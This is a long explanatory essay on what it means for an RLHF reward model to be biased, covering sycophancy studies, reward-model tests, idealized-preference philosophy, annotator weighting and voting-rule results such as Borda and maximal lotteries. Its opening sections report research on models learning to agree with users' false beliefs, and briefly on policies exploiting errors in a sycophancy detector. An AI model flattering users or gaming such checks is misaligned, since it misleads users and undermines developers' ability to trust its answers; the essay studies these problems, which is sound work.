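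When optimization is weak, the direction of the change depends on the difference between the two average rewards, which is B under the assumptions above. Strong optimization gives more weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses score 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. If the policy starts with an even split, weak optimization (β = 10) raises the share of agreeing responses slightly, to 51%. Strong optimization (β = 1) lowers it to 15%, because the policy concentrates on the rare corrections that score 5.

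The same thing happens when a developer samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The rate of agreement changes by N times the covariance between agreement and U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. As N grows, only responses near the top of the ranking matter.

### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with the user. They took trivia and other factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to an earlier answer. They had a language model generate 128 responses to each prompt, instructing it to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the rest. They scored the responses with three open reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

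The reward models favored correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40% of them the agreeing responses had the higher average score. This fraction was similar for all three models. When the researchers sampled responses from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of samples on prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and fell on the others. That separate model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

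The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The instruction to support the user may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some prompts contained no factual error. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and the user suggests the correct answer in one of the listed templates. The reward models were small compared with deployed systems.

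More importantly for the question of bias, nobody measured B. The experiment tests the steps from reward model to policy, but the step from annotators to reward model is supported only by the theorem. A reward model could favor agreement on these prompts because its annotators did, or because it generalized badly from other comparisons. Shapira and colleagues cite separate evidence from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

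### A penalty that stops at the starting policy

The proposed correction subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every agreeing response to a prompt with a false premise, where

λ = max(0, β·log(m₁/m₀)).

Shapira and colleagues prove that training on the corrected reward gives the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, out of all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting policy does. They don't test the correction, but they note that earlier work found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

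With only L and S, λ is 0.405 and the corrected gap is 0. The corrected reward no longer favors L, but on reflection the annotators would want a gap of −0.619. A starting policy that gave the agreeable answer half the time would still do so after training on the corrected reward, whereas training on the reflective gap with β = 1 would reduce that to 35%. The correction therefore uses the starting policy's rate of agreement as its reference, and that rate may itself be too high. The correction also requires a program that detects agreement and identifies false premises, and a policy trained against such a program may learn to exploit its errors.

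### The state an annotator is in

Some errors may come more from annotators' working conditions than from the responses they compare. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. Random moods would average out over many annotators, but a shift in the same direction among many of them would not. If a fraction f of the annotations comes from people in such a state, and the state changes the win share by δ, the overall share changes by f·δ.

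In the example, 20% of annotations come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, so its overall win share rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The fitted reward gap moves from 0 to log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. That shift is small for a single pair, but if it recurs across all prompts about grief or loneliness, it will favor the comforting response each time. With β = 0.1, the shift multiplies the odds of the comforting response over the alternative by about 3.3.

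Shared working conditions would also make the error harder to estimate. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the size of the shift, which stays at three percentage points.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure the fraction of strained annotators, the size of the effect or the correlation. They cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labelers, but say that direct evidence about people who rank responses is limited. Their audit would compare models' responses to 200 prompts, including prompts about trauma and loneliness, and record features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. They have planned, but not yet run, a pilot study to check whether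 these features can be measured reliably. Showing that strain causes the pattern would require records of individual annotators or a controlled experiment.

Even if the audit offers only a hypothesis, it shows a weakness in testing reward models against held-out choices. If the same strained annotators supply the test data, a model that has learned the effect of strain on their choices will pass the test.

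The example treats 0.50, the share without strain, as the reference. But a person in distress may want comfort first and advice later, and an annotator under strain may understand this better than a rested one. Before we call the change an error and correct the data, we need an account of which conditions improve a person's judgment.

### What philosophers have meant by reflection

Philosophers met this problem when they tried to say what is good for a person. Many wanted to base the answer on the person's own desires, but people often want things that disappoint them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The usual remedy is a full-information account, on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew what each option was like. Henry Sidgwick,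 the Victorian moral philosopher, described such a person as having "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

Later versions differ in what they idealize. In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people reveal through their behavior from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi also excluded malicious and envious preferences when adding up people's interests. This goes beyond correcting mistakes, because a well-informed person can still be malicious.

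Peter Railton's 1986 version involves two selves. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes it as the view that something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my actual situation, would want me to want it. The two selves may need different things. Someone who knows a city well has no use for a map of it, but would want a visitor to carry one. Similarly, annotators who have just read a full fact-check may find a careful explanation tedious, although they would have needed it before reading the fact-check. A developer who wants the annotators' informed judgment should ask them which response they would recommend to someone who hasn't seen the fact-check.

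Shemmer argues that the informed self can reasonably want me to have a desire only if there is a rational way for me to acquire it, so the advice is also limited to what that self could reliably convey to me.

Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to everyone. His 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. An AI system would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. By the time he wrote *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considered this unworkable as a goal for a first attempt at very advanced AI, because the system would have to learn something too complicated. One can accept that the goal is unworkable and still regard extrapolated preference as the right standard for measuring error.

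These accounts need adjustment before they apply to reward models, because they concern what is good for the person choosing, whereas annotators usually judge answers meant for somebody else. A developer can still borrow the procedure of asking how a judgment would change under better conditions.

### Why the informed judgment should count

The philosopher David Enoch questions the reason for idealizing preferences. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, Enoch argues, if a person's preferences make things good for that person, there is no reason to correct those preferences. If we correct them to track something independent, then that is the real standard.

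The objection has some force for reward models. When S is accurate and L isn't, a developer could use accuracy as the reference instead of reflection. This works for trivia questions, but it doesn't determine how to weigh accuracy against kindness or brevity when an answer can't have all three.

Sobel replies that information has a purpose even if nothing independent of desire makes an option good. A desire based on a false picture is a desire for the option as the person imagines it. A careful ice cream tasting might include cleansing the palate and varying the order of the flavors. The organizers need no view about which flavor the taster ought to like, because they only want the taster to find out what each one is like. By the same reasoning, an annotator who picked L in the belief that its claims were true wanted a long, friendly, accurate answer, which L was not. I find this the most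 convincing defense of the reflective standard for cases of factual error.

Norlin's (1995) review summarizes a different doubt about authority, which Connie Rosati raised the same year. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. To understand every option fully, the informed self may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks. Someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of themselves would recommend, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order the chocolate pie that an imaginary chocolate lover would want.

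Philosophers have answered this objection in several ways. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts personal ideals among a person's existing motivations, so someone may already have a reason to listen to a self they would like to become. Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that something can be good for people only if they are capable of caring about it. Sobel points out that we readily ask local people which restaurants are good, and don't feel alienated from the preferences we would form if we knew the town as they do. Rosati was not persuaded, and wrote in a later article of having "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any theory that defines welfare by desire.

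The restaurant example works because local knowledge helps us satisfy tastes we already have. It gives less support to an idealization that changes those tastes. If a developer predicts that users would enjoy blunt answers after ten years of philosophical training, current users can fairly ask why that preference should govern the answers they get today.

### Whether one person could hold all the relevant experience

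The idea of a fully informed self may not be coherent. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable" and gave a first kiss as one example. To know what each of many possible first kisses would be like, the informed self would have to experience them all, but only one of them could be its first.

The idealized person could learn what different lives are like in two obvious ways, and the blogger Gwern reconstructs Sobel's case against both in *Against utilitarianism*. In the serial version, the idealized person lives through one possible life after another and remembers them all. Each life changes how the next one feels, so the order matters and the later lives are no longer what the actual person would have experienced. In the amnesia version, the idealized person forgets each life before starting the next. This keeps the experiences separate,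 but the resulting judgments come from different points of view and may contradict one another.

According to Norlin, Rosati has a related worry that some choices shape the person who would have to judge them. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness changes one's tastes, unlike choosing licorice ice cream over peach. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives might have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

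Preferences can also depend on the path a person takes. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes a case in which you will prefer being unmarried if you marry, and being married if you don't. More information doesn't help here, because you may know all this in advance. Similarly, people who spend a year with a blunt chatbot might come to prefer bluntness, though the same people might have come to prefer gentleness after a year with a gentle one, and neither preference need be a mistake.

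Gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism* that the objections assume an idealized self that never errs, a condition no moral system could meet. A commenter on the same page suggests that when some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, we should call the two lives incomparable and accept that the standard cannot rank every pair of lives.

For a reward model, that would replace a single correct gap with a range. Suppose L's reflective share is between 30% and 40%, depending on what the annotators learn first. The correct gap is then between −0.847 and −0.405, and a model that outputs +0.405 is biased toward L by at least 0.81 whichever order we choose. If the range ran from 40% to 60%, we couldn't say which response deserved the higher score. A developer can therefore use a reference that depends on the order of learning, but only for pairs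 where the orders agree on which response should score higher.

### Correcting only acknowledged errors

The objections weaken further if reflection requires less than full information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only freedom from false beliefs, and David Lewis only an accurate imagination. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments don't apply to accounts limited to what a person is capable of knowing, and that Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. An annotator who is rested and has looked up the facts nearly fits this description. Comparing L with S takes a reliable source and perhaps ten minutes, and doesn't require living through several possible lives.

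A developer could correct only the errors that annotators would acknowledge as their own. The developer would show the annotators who picked L the evidence that it contains a mistake, then let them choose again. Some will switch and say that they had missed the mistake. Others will keep their choice, perhaps because they think the user needed encouragement more than a correction. On this modest version of the view, the reference changes only for those who switch. The change has authority because it comes from the annotators themselves, and the developer doesn't have to decide that kindness matters less than accuracy.

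This test can fail because some people won't admit a mistake and others will defer to whoever presents the evidence. A second choice made under pressure may be worse than the first, and the person who selects the evidence can influence the result. It is also unclear whether recorded choices alone could show which ones people would take back. The test is most reliable for plain factual errors. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage or have a child, an annotator has no fact-check to consult, and the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati raise apply in full.

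Much disagreement also remains after modest reflection. In the running example, checking the facts brings groups A and B closer together, but A still likes the long answer more than B does. Part of the idea of coherent extrapolated volition is the hope that people's wishes would converge if everyone knew enough and had grown up together for long enough. Giving annotators ten minutes and a reference book doesn't ensure that convergence, so the reflective share still depends on how many members of each group the developer hired.

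## The view that an unbiased model represents a whole population

A few hundred paid annotators can supply the comparisons for a chatbot that millions of people later use. The result affects the users, so on this view the scores should match the users' preferences, regardless of whom the developer hired. In the running example, half the users are in group A and half are in group B, so the correct gap between L (the long agreeable answer) and S (the short correction) is −0.201. A model that outputs +0.405 is biased toward L because the developer hired four members of group A for every member of B.

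People who hold this view don't treat disagreement as noise around one shared truth. If it were noise, the two groups' win shares for L would converge as comparisons accumulated, but in the example they stay at 70% and 20%.

How much people disagree depends on the subject. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate the importance of various chatbot qualities from 0 to 100. Ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 and varied fairly little, while ratings for value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely. A representative panel therefore adds little for questions about trivia and matters most for questions about religion, politics or how to raise a child.

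Another argument for this view is political. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes a method for training a model on public input, cites research showing that language models express the values of only a limited part of society. If a handful of companies supply the systems that most people use, a group whose views are missing can't easily find an alternative. Some developers have started to consult the public. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank responses for a dataset called CoVal, which it presents as a tool for understanding disagreement rather than a record of correct answers.

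A developer who accepts this view has two separate problems. The first is whom the annotators represent, which depends on sampling and weighting. The second is how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, which remains a problem even with a perfectly representative panel.

### Making the annotators resemble the population

*Rejected Dialects*, a study of how reward models treat African American Language, notes that little is known about who annotates most reward datasets. Where records exist, they can show a large skew. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one crowdsourced project whose annotators were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. Kirk and colleagues tried to avoid this by recruiting British and American samples to match the census. Those samples still departed somewhat from the census figures, and the dataset as a whole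 skews white, Western and educated and includes only English speakers.

Survey researchers correct such skews by weighting. Each person in a group gets the weight

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

In the example, each member of A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each member of B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted win share of L is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.45, which is the users' share. A developer can get this result by multiplying each comparison's loss by the annotator's weight, or by including every comparison from B four times. Weighting raises the variance, and by a standard approximation, 1,000 comparisons weighted this way carry about as much information as 640 from a representative sample.

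Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested the idea on classifiers of offensive tweets. They simulated two equally common types of annotator, one quicker to take offense than the other, and trained classifiers on panels with different mixtures of the two. To correct a panel with six annotators of one type and three of the other, they duplicated the labels from the three. A classifier trained on the corrected panel predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced panel. With the uncorrected panels, the error grew as the two types differed more in how they labeled tweets. The F1 score, which measures only the yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between panels, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem. On hate speech, which was rare in the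 data, the correction helped only with ambiguous tweets.

Weighting works in these simulations because the annotators of each type behave exactly like everyone else of that type. A real person who labels data for a living may not be typical of their age group or region, and weighting cannot make up for a group with no annotators. The developer also has to define the population. All adults, all current users and everyone affected by the answers are different groups, and counting conversations instead of users gives heavy users more influence. Matching the sample to the chosen group provides statistical grounds for thinking that the two are alike, but it does not give the annotators authority to speak for the group.

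It is hard to tell from a finished reward model whose preferences it learned. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The overall closeness of the match depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. A reward model also inherits opinions from the language model it starts from, so this result doesn't mean the annotators came from the South.

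Representative annotators also can't show a preference for a response they never see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. People within every country varied widely in whether they chose responses expressing, for instance, secular or traditional values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. When they sampled four responses at a time, on average only 15% of the sets contained any that leaned traditional. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values in a single output raised the figure to 60%. Without a step like this, a developer could weight the annotators perfectly and still learn almost nothing about what religious users want to hear.

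### The rule hidden in the standard loss

Even with a perfect sample of the population, training has to turn conflicting choices into one score per response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models trained on mixed annotators with the Bradley-Terry loss rank each response by its average performance against all the others. This amounts to a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

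The proof, as Halpern and colleagues give it, is short. Take one prompt, and let D(y) be the probability that the developer samples response y for a comparison. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for every response, training minimizes

loss = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y beats z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all pairs y and z, and a response ties with itself. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

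Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y beats z),

with both sums over z. The right side is the Borda score of y, its average win share against the responses the developer samples. The left side is the average win share that the fitted scores predict. It depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. The annotators don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model for this to hold. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the implicit rewards of direct preference optimization follow the same order.

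With only two responses, the Borda order is the same as the majority's order. With three, the orders can differ. Suppose 60% of people rank X above Y above Z, 40% rank Y above Z above X, and everyone chooses accordingly. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.60. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z 100% of the time, so its score is 0.70. The fitted model gives Y a reward about 0.31 higher than X's and predicts that 58% of people prefer Y to X, but only 40% do.

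Developers who first reduce each pair to its majority verdict, which can look like data cleaning, get a different rule. If the verdicts reflect the whole population, every win share becomes 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of majority contests it wins. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, another classic voting method. X now wins two contests, Y wins one and Z none, so the winner changes to X.

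The theorem describes an ideal case in which each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model can't do this, because the same parameters produce every score. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the Borda rule always ranks the preferred response higher. Halpern and colleagues report that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model ranks it lower for some populations.

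### A mild majority and a minority with much at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, American federal aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have well-off parents and would rather read something else. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and leaves poorer students without advice they need to pay for college.

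Suppose 80% of customers are well off and lose 1 point of benefit when the answer includes the grant, while the poorer 20% gain 20 points. Including the grant changes the average benefit by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2 points. But if everyone picks the answer that suits them, the version with the grant wins 20% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is log(0.20/0.80) = −1.39. The gap would be the same whether the poorer customers gained 2 points or 2,000.

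Part of the problem may be that the customers don't represent all the students the developer hopes to serve. Weighting their answers to match that population wouldn't solve the whole problem. If poorer students made up 40% of the population, the grant would still lose by 60% to 40% even with that weighting.

Ignoring the size of a benefit can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda scores give less weight to extreme preferences than an average of benefits would, and that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order by average benefit when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The two orders differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, as it is with the grant. For such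 cases, they propose reward models that output a distribution of scores instead of a single number.

### Medium-length summaries

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which nobody is rich or poor and the three types of reader are equally common. The rewards are as follows.

| Type of reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
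| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

Each reader chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. A medium summary beats a long one with probability σ(−3) = 0.047 among readers who love long summaries and σ(1) = 0.731 among the other two types, which averages to (0.047 + 0.731 + 0.731)/3 = 0.503. The same calculation applies against a short summary, so the medium summary wins about 50.3% of the time against each rival. It therefore has the highest Borda score, although its average reward is the lowest.

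Strong dislike counts for little more than moderate dislike because the logistic curve flattens out. A response that is 3 points worse already loses 95% of the time, so one that is 10 points worse can lose only slightly more often.

The reversal is so small that a developer would need roughly 100,000 comparisons to tell 50.3% from an even split. The error in the scores matters more. By average reward, medium summaries should score 0.333 below the others, but the fitted model scores them 0.013 above, a bias of about 0.35. If the starting policy produced short and medium summaries equally often, training on the average rewards with a penalty of β = 0.1 would make a short summary 28 times as likely as a medium one. Training on the fitted scores would leave the two nearly equally likely.

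Shirali and colleagues also tested a more realistic case. They took real chatbot conversations, invented three types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained a reward model on choices from randomly drawn types. The model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, so for this kind of disagreement between users, the hidden rule affected at most about a tenth of the pairs.

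### Responses that reorder other responses

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of user and three responses.

| Type of user | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 beats Response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons. Response 1 beats Response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, while Response 2 beats it in only 52.0%. If Response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, Response 2 gets a higher fitted score than Response 1. If the developer raises Response 3's share above about 3.7%, to 4% for example, Response 1 gets the higher score because it wins more often against Response 3. This change in ranking happens even though users' preferences stay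 the same, and unlimited data would not prevent it.

To see whether this happens outside invented cases, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions (about 20%), some change in how often each option appears would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would change the winner. For half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to alter the ranking. Survey options are not chatbot responses, but the test suggests that how responses are sampled can change the ranking for a sizable minority of questions.

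Near-duplicates have the same effect as a higher sampling rate. Language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings, and each paraphrase makes that content appear more often as an opponent. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that adding a response very close to an existing one should barely change any score, and that the two should score nearly the same. They prove that standard fitting fails this requirement.

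Their remedy gives crowded responses less weight. The developer represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square that has responses at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the third response, the copy and the original have weights of 0.395 and 0.025. Their total is 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375. If all responses counted equally, that corner's share would have risen from a third to a half.

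Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted version meets their requirement as long as people value similar responses similarly. They also tried it on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest standard reward from romance to art, while the weighted rewards stayed about the same. They acknowledge that a single staged example doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. The method also changes the reference without making it neutral, because the weights depend on how the developer measures similarity and on which responses count as possible, and neither comes from the population.

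### Whether one rule has the best claim

Shirali and colleagues argue that averaging has a special status among ways to combine people's rewards. Choices don't determine the zero point of each person's rewards, just as they don't determine a reward model's. A sensible rule should therefore rank responses the same way wherever those zero points lie. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a rule computes a response's combined score from people's rewards for that response alone, then under weak conditions it meets this requirement only if it is affine, meaning a weighted sum of those rewards plus a constant, and the average is the case with equal weights.

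The Pell Grant example shows how the max-min rule, which picks whatever is best for the person who fares worst, can give different results even when everyone's choices stay the same. If leaving out the grant information is worth 0 to everyone, and including it is worth −1 to well-off students and +20 to poorer ones, max-min leaves it out because the lowest score is higher without it. If the poorer students start 30 points lower, which changes none of their choices, they end up at −10 with the information and −30 without it, so max-min includes it. The average favors including it by 3.2 points in both cases.

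This is a good argument against deriving a max-min answer directly from comparison data, but it is weaker as a general defense of averaging. It excludes egalitarian rules only if nothing except choices can set the zero points, and a developer who knows that some students can't afford college has a good reason to start them lower. It doesn't exclude the Borda rule either, as Shirali and colleagues acknowledge, because a Borda score also depends on people's rewards for the other responses.

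Averaging people's rewards assumes that they are in the same units, which they may not be. If one person picks a favorite 98% of the time and another 73%, the Bradley-Terry model assigns them reward gaps of about 4 and 1. The first person may have four times as much at stake, or may just be a more careful annotator. Even if we choose the average as the goal, we can't in general recover it from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and allow that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

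Egalitarian rules appeal to people who think that a single system for everyone should not give some people large gains by making others worse off. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits, ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, and so does max-min. On the rewards given above, both rules would also rank the medium summary first. Shirali and colleagues present that result as a failure, but whether it is depends on whether we mind that each of the other lengths is worth nothing to two of the three types of reader.

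Supporters of Borda argue that it rewards broad acceptability. According to Halpern and colleagues, it tends to select a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. Critics reply that this favors bland responses over distinctive ones. People can also manipulate Borda by misreporting their preferences. In the example with X, Y and Z, the 60% who like X best could falsely report that they prefer Z to Y. Y's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and X would come first. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but members of the public might if they know that their rankings will shape a widely used chatbot.

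Others think that a majority's favorite should win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a language model should return the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other in majority contests, when there is one. X is a Condorcet winner. Some populations have none, because majority preferences can be circular. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That can't hold for every population. With three responses and all six rankings equally likely, only about 9% of large populations have a cycle, and people's real preferences are usually more alike than this assumes.

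A maximal lottery deals with cycles by assigning probabilities to responses instead of choosing a single winner. On average, a response drawn from it wins at least half the time against a response drawn from any other distribution. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is always chosen. In a symmetrical cycle of three, each response has a one-third chance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that this is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both of two conditions. Roughly, if two groups would choose the same lottery, they should still choose it when they merge, and adding variants of a response should not affect the chances of the others. Exact copies therefore do no harm, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can.

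Maximal lotteries also come with a guarantee about average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how far a method that sees only comparisons can fall short of the best achievable average in the worst case. Let η measure how reliably people choose what benefits them more. When η is large, training toward a maximal lottery falls short by a factor of about η/2, which is the best any method can do. Standard RLHF can fall short by a factor of at least about η, and by much more when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The guarantee for maximal lotteries doesn't help the poorer students, because a maximal lottery follows the majority and leaves the grant out.

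The rules give these answers in the three examples:

| Rule | Pell Grant | Summary length | X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Include it | Short or long | Depends on strength of preference |
| Borda | Leave it out | Medium | Y |
| Copeland | Leave it out | Medium | X |
| Max-min | Depends on zero points | Medium, on the rewards given | Depends on strength of preference |
| Maximal lottery | Leave it out | Medium | X |

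Average reward differs from all the other rules on summary length, and Borda differs from the majority rules only in the last column. A maximal lottery specifies how often to give each response rather than how good it is, so a developer who adopted one would have to give up the idea of a correct reward gap. Two users who asked the same question might then get different answers purely by chance.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

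The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. When there are at least three responses, no rule for turning any collection of individual rankings into one collective ranking can meet all three of these seemingly reasonable conditions: the collective ranking puts Y above Z if everyone does, no single person always gets their way, and the order of two responses depends only on how people rank those two.

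Borda fails the last one, independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the earlier example, X beats Y by 60% to 40% without Z, but Y comes first when Z is included, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. The same dependence on other responses causes the flip at a sampling rate of 3.7% and the trouble with near-duplicates.

The theorem applies to rules that turn rankings into a ranking, but a rule can use other inputs or produce other outputs. Average reward uses strength of preference, which rankings don't contain. Maximal lotteries produce probabilities, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that they satisfy the independence condition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly calls such impossibility results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. It is still meaningful to speak of a population's preferences,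 but the results imply that "unbiased for the population" has no definite meaning until someone has picked a rule and accepted its tradeoffs.

In practice, that choice is made in the training code. In the experiments in *Differential Voting* (2026), changing the loss function was enough to change which classical voting rule the fitted scores followed. A developer who keeps the standard loss gets the Borda rule by default, and the results of that rule depend on which responses happened to be in the data.

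## The view that bias exists only relative to a standard someone has chosen

The views described so far give three different correct gaps between L, the long agreeable answer, and S, the short correction. The gap is +0.405 based on the annotators' choices, −0.619 based on their choices on reflection, and −0.201 based on the users' choices. On a fourth view, a reward model is biased only relative to a standard someone has chosen. A model with a gap of +0.405 is unbiased relative to the annotators' choices and biased toward L relative to the users' choices, and on this view neither verdict is more correct than the other.

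The statistical definition supports this view, since it requires an estimand, the quantity being estimated. One output can match two references only if the references agree, and in this example no two of them do, so no reward model could be unbiased without qualification, however much data it learned from. The view also explains how two engineers can agree on every measurement and still dispute whether a model is biased toward L, because one is comparing it with the annotators and the other with the users. Anyone who calls a model biased or unbiased should therefore state the standard they are using.

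### Bias as departure from a norm

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, apply this idea to algorithms in general. They use "bias" neutrally, to mean any deviation from a standard. An estimate that misses the true population value has a statistical bias, and a judgment that departs from a moral norm has a moral bias. The same system can be biased by one standard and not by another. A self-driving car that learned only from traffic in Pittsburgh may be an unbiased model of driving there but a badly biased model of driving in the United States.

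Statistical and moral standards can also conflict. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that will help allocate health care. If the present allocation is unjust, training the algorithm on accurate data would help preserve it, so the developers might deliberately use data that reflect the allocation they think right, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. In other cases, a variable such as gender improves predictions but morally ought not to influence them, so no version of the system is unbiased by every standard. Danks and London conclude that the "bare accusation" of bias is uninformative, because it leaves out which norm the algorithm departs from, by how much, and whether the departure is objectionable once everything is considered.

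The same conflict arises when a developer lowers the scores of flattering answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, such a correction moved reward models further from people's choices. The correction failed if the standard is what people pick, but it may have succeeded if the standard is that assistants should not flatter. Stinson (2025) points out in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* that statistical biases can also give rise to morally important ones, as may happen when a developer hires few members of group B and the chatbot then serves them worse.

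The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a related account in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). Kishore's (2024) review of *Bias* quotes its central idea, that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word, which fits a judge who favors one race, from a non-pejorative sense, which fits a coin that lands heads too often. In the pejorative sense, the norm has to be genuine and not merely conventional or statistical, whereas Danks and London count deviation from any standard as bias. Kelly would not accept that a developer can create a genuine norm just by adopting one.

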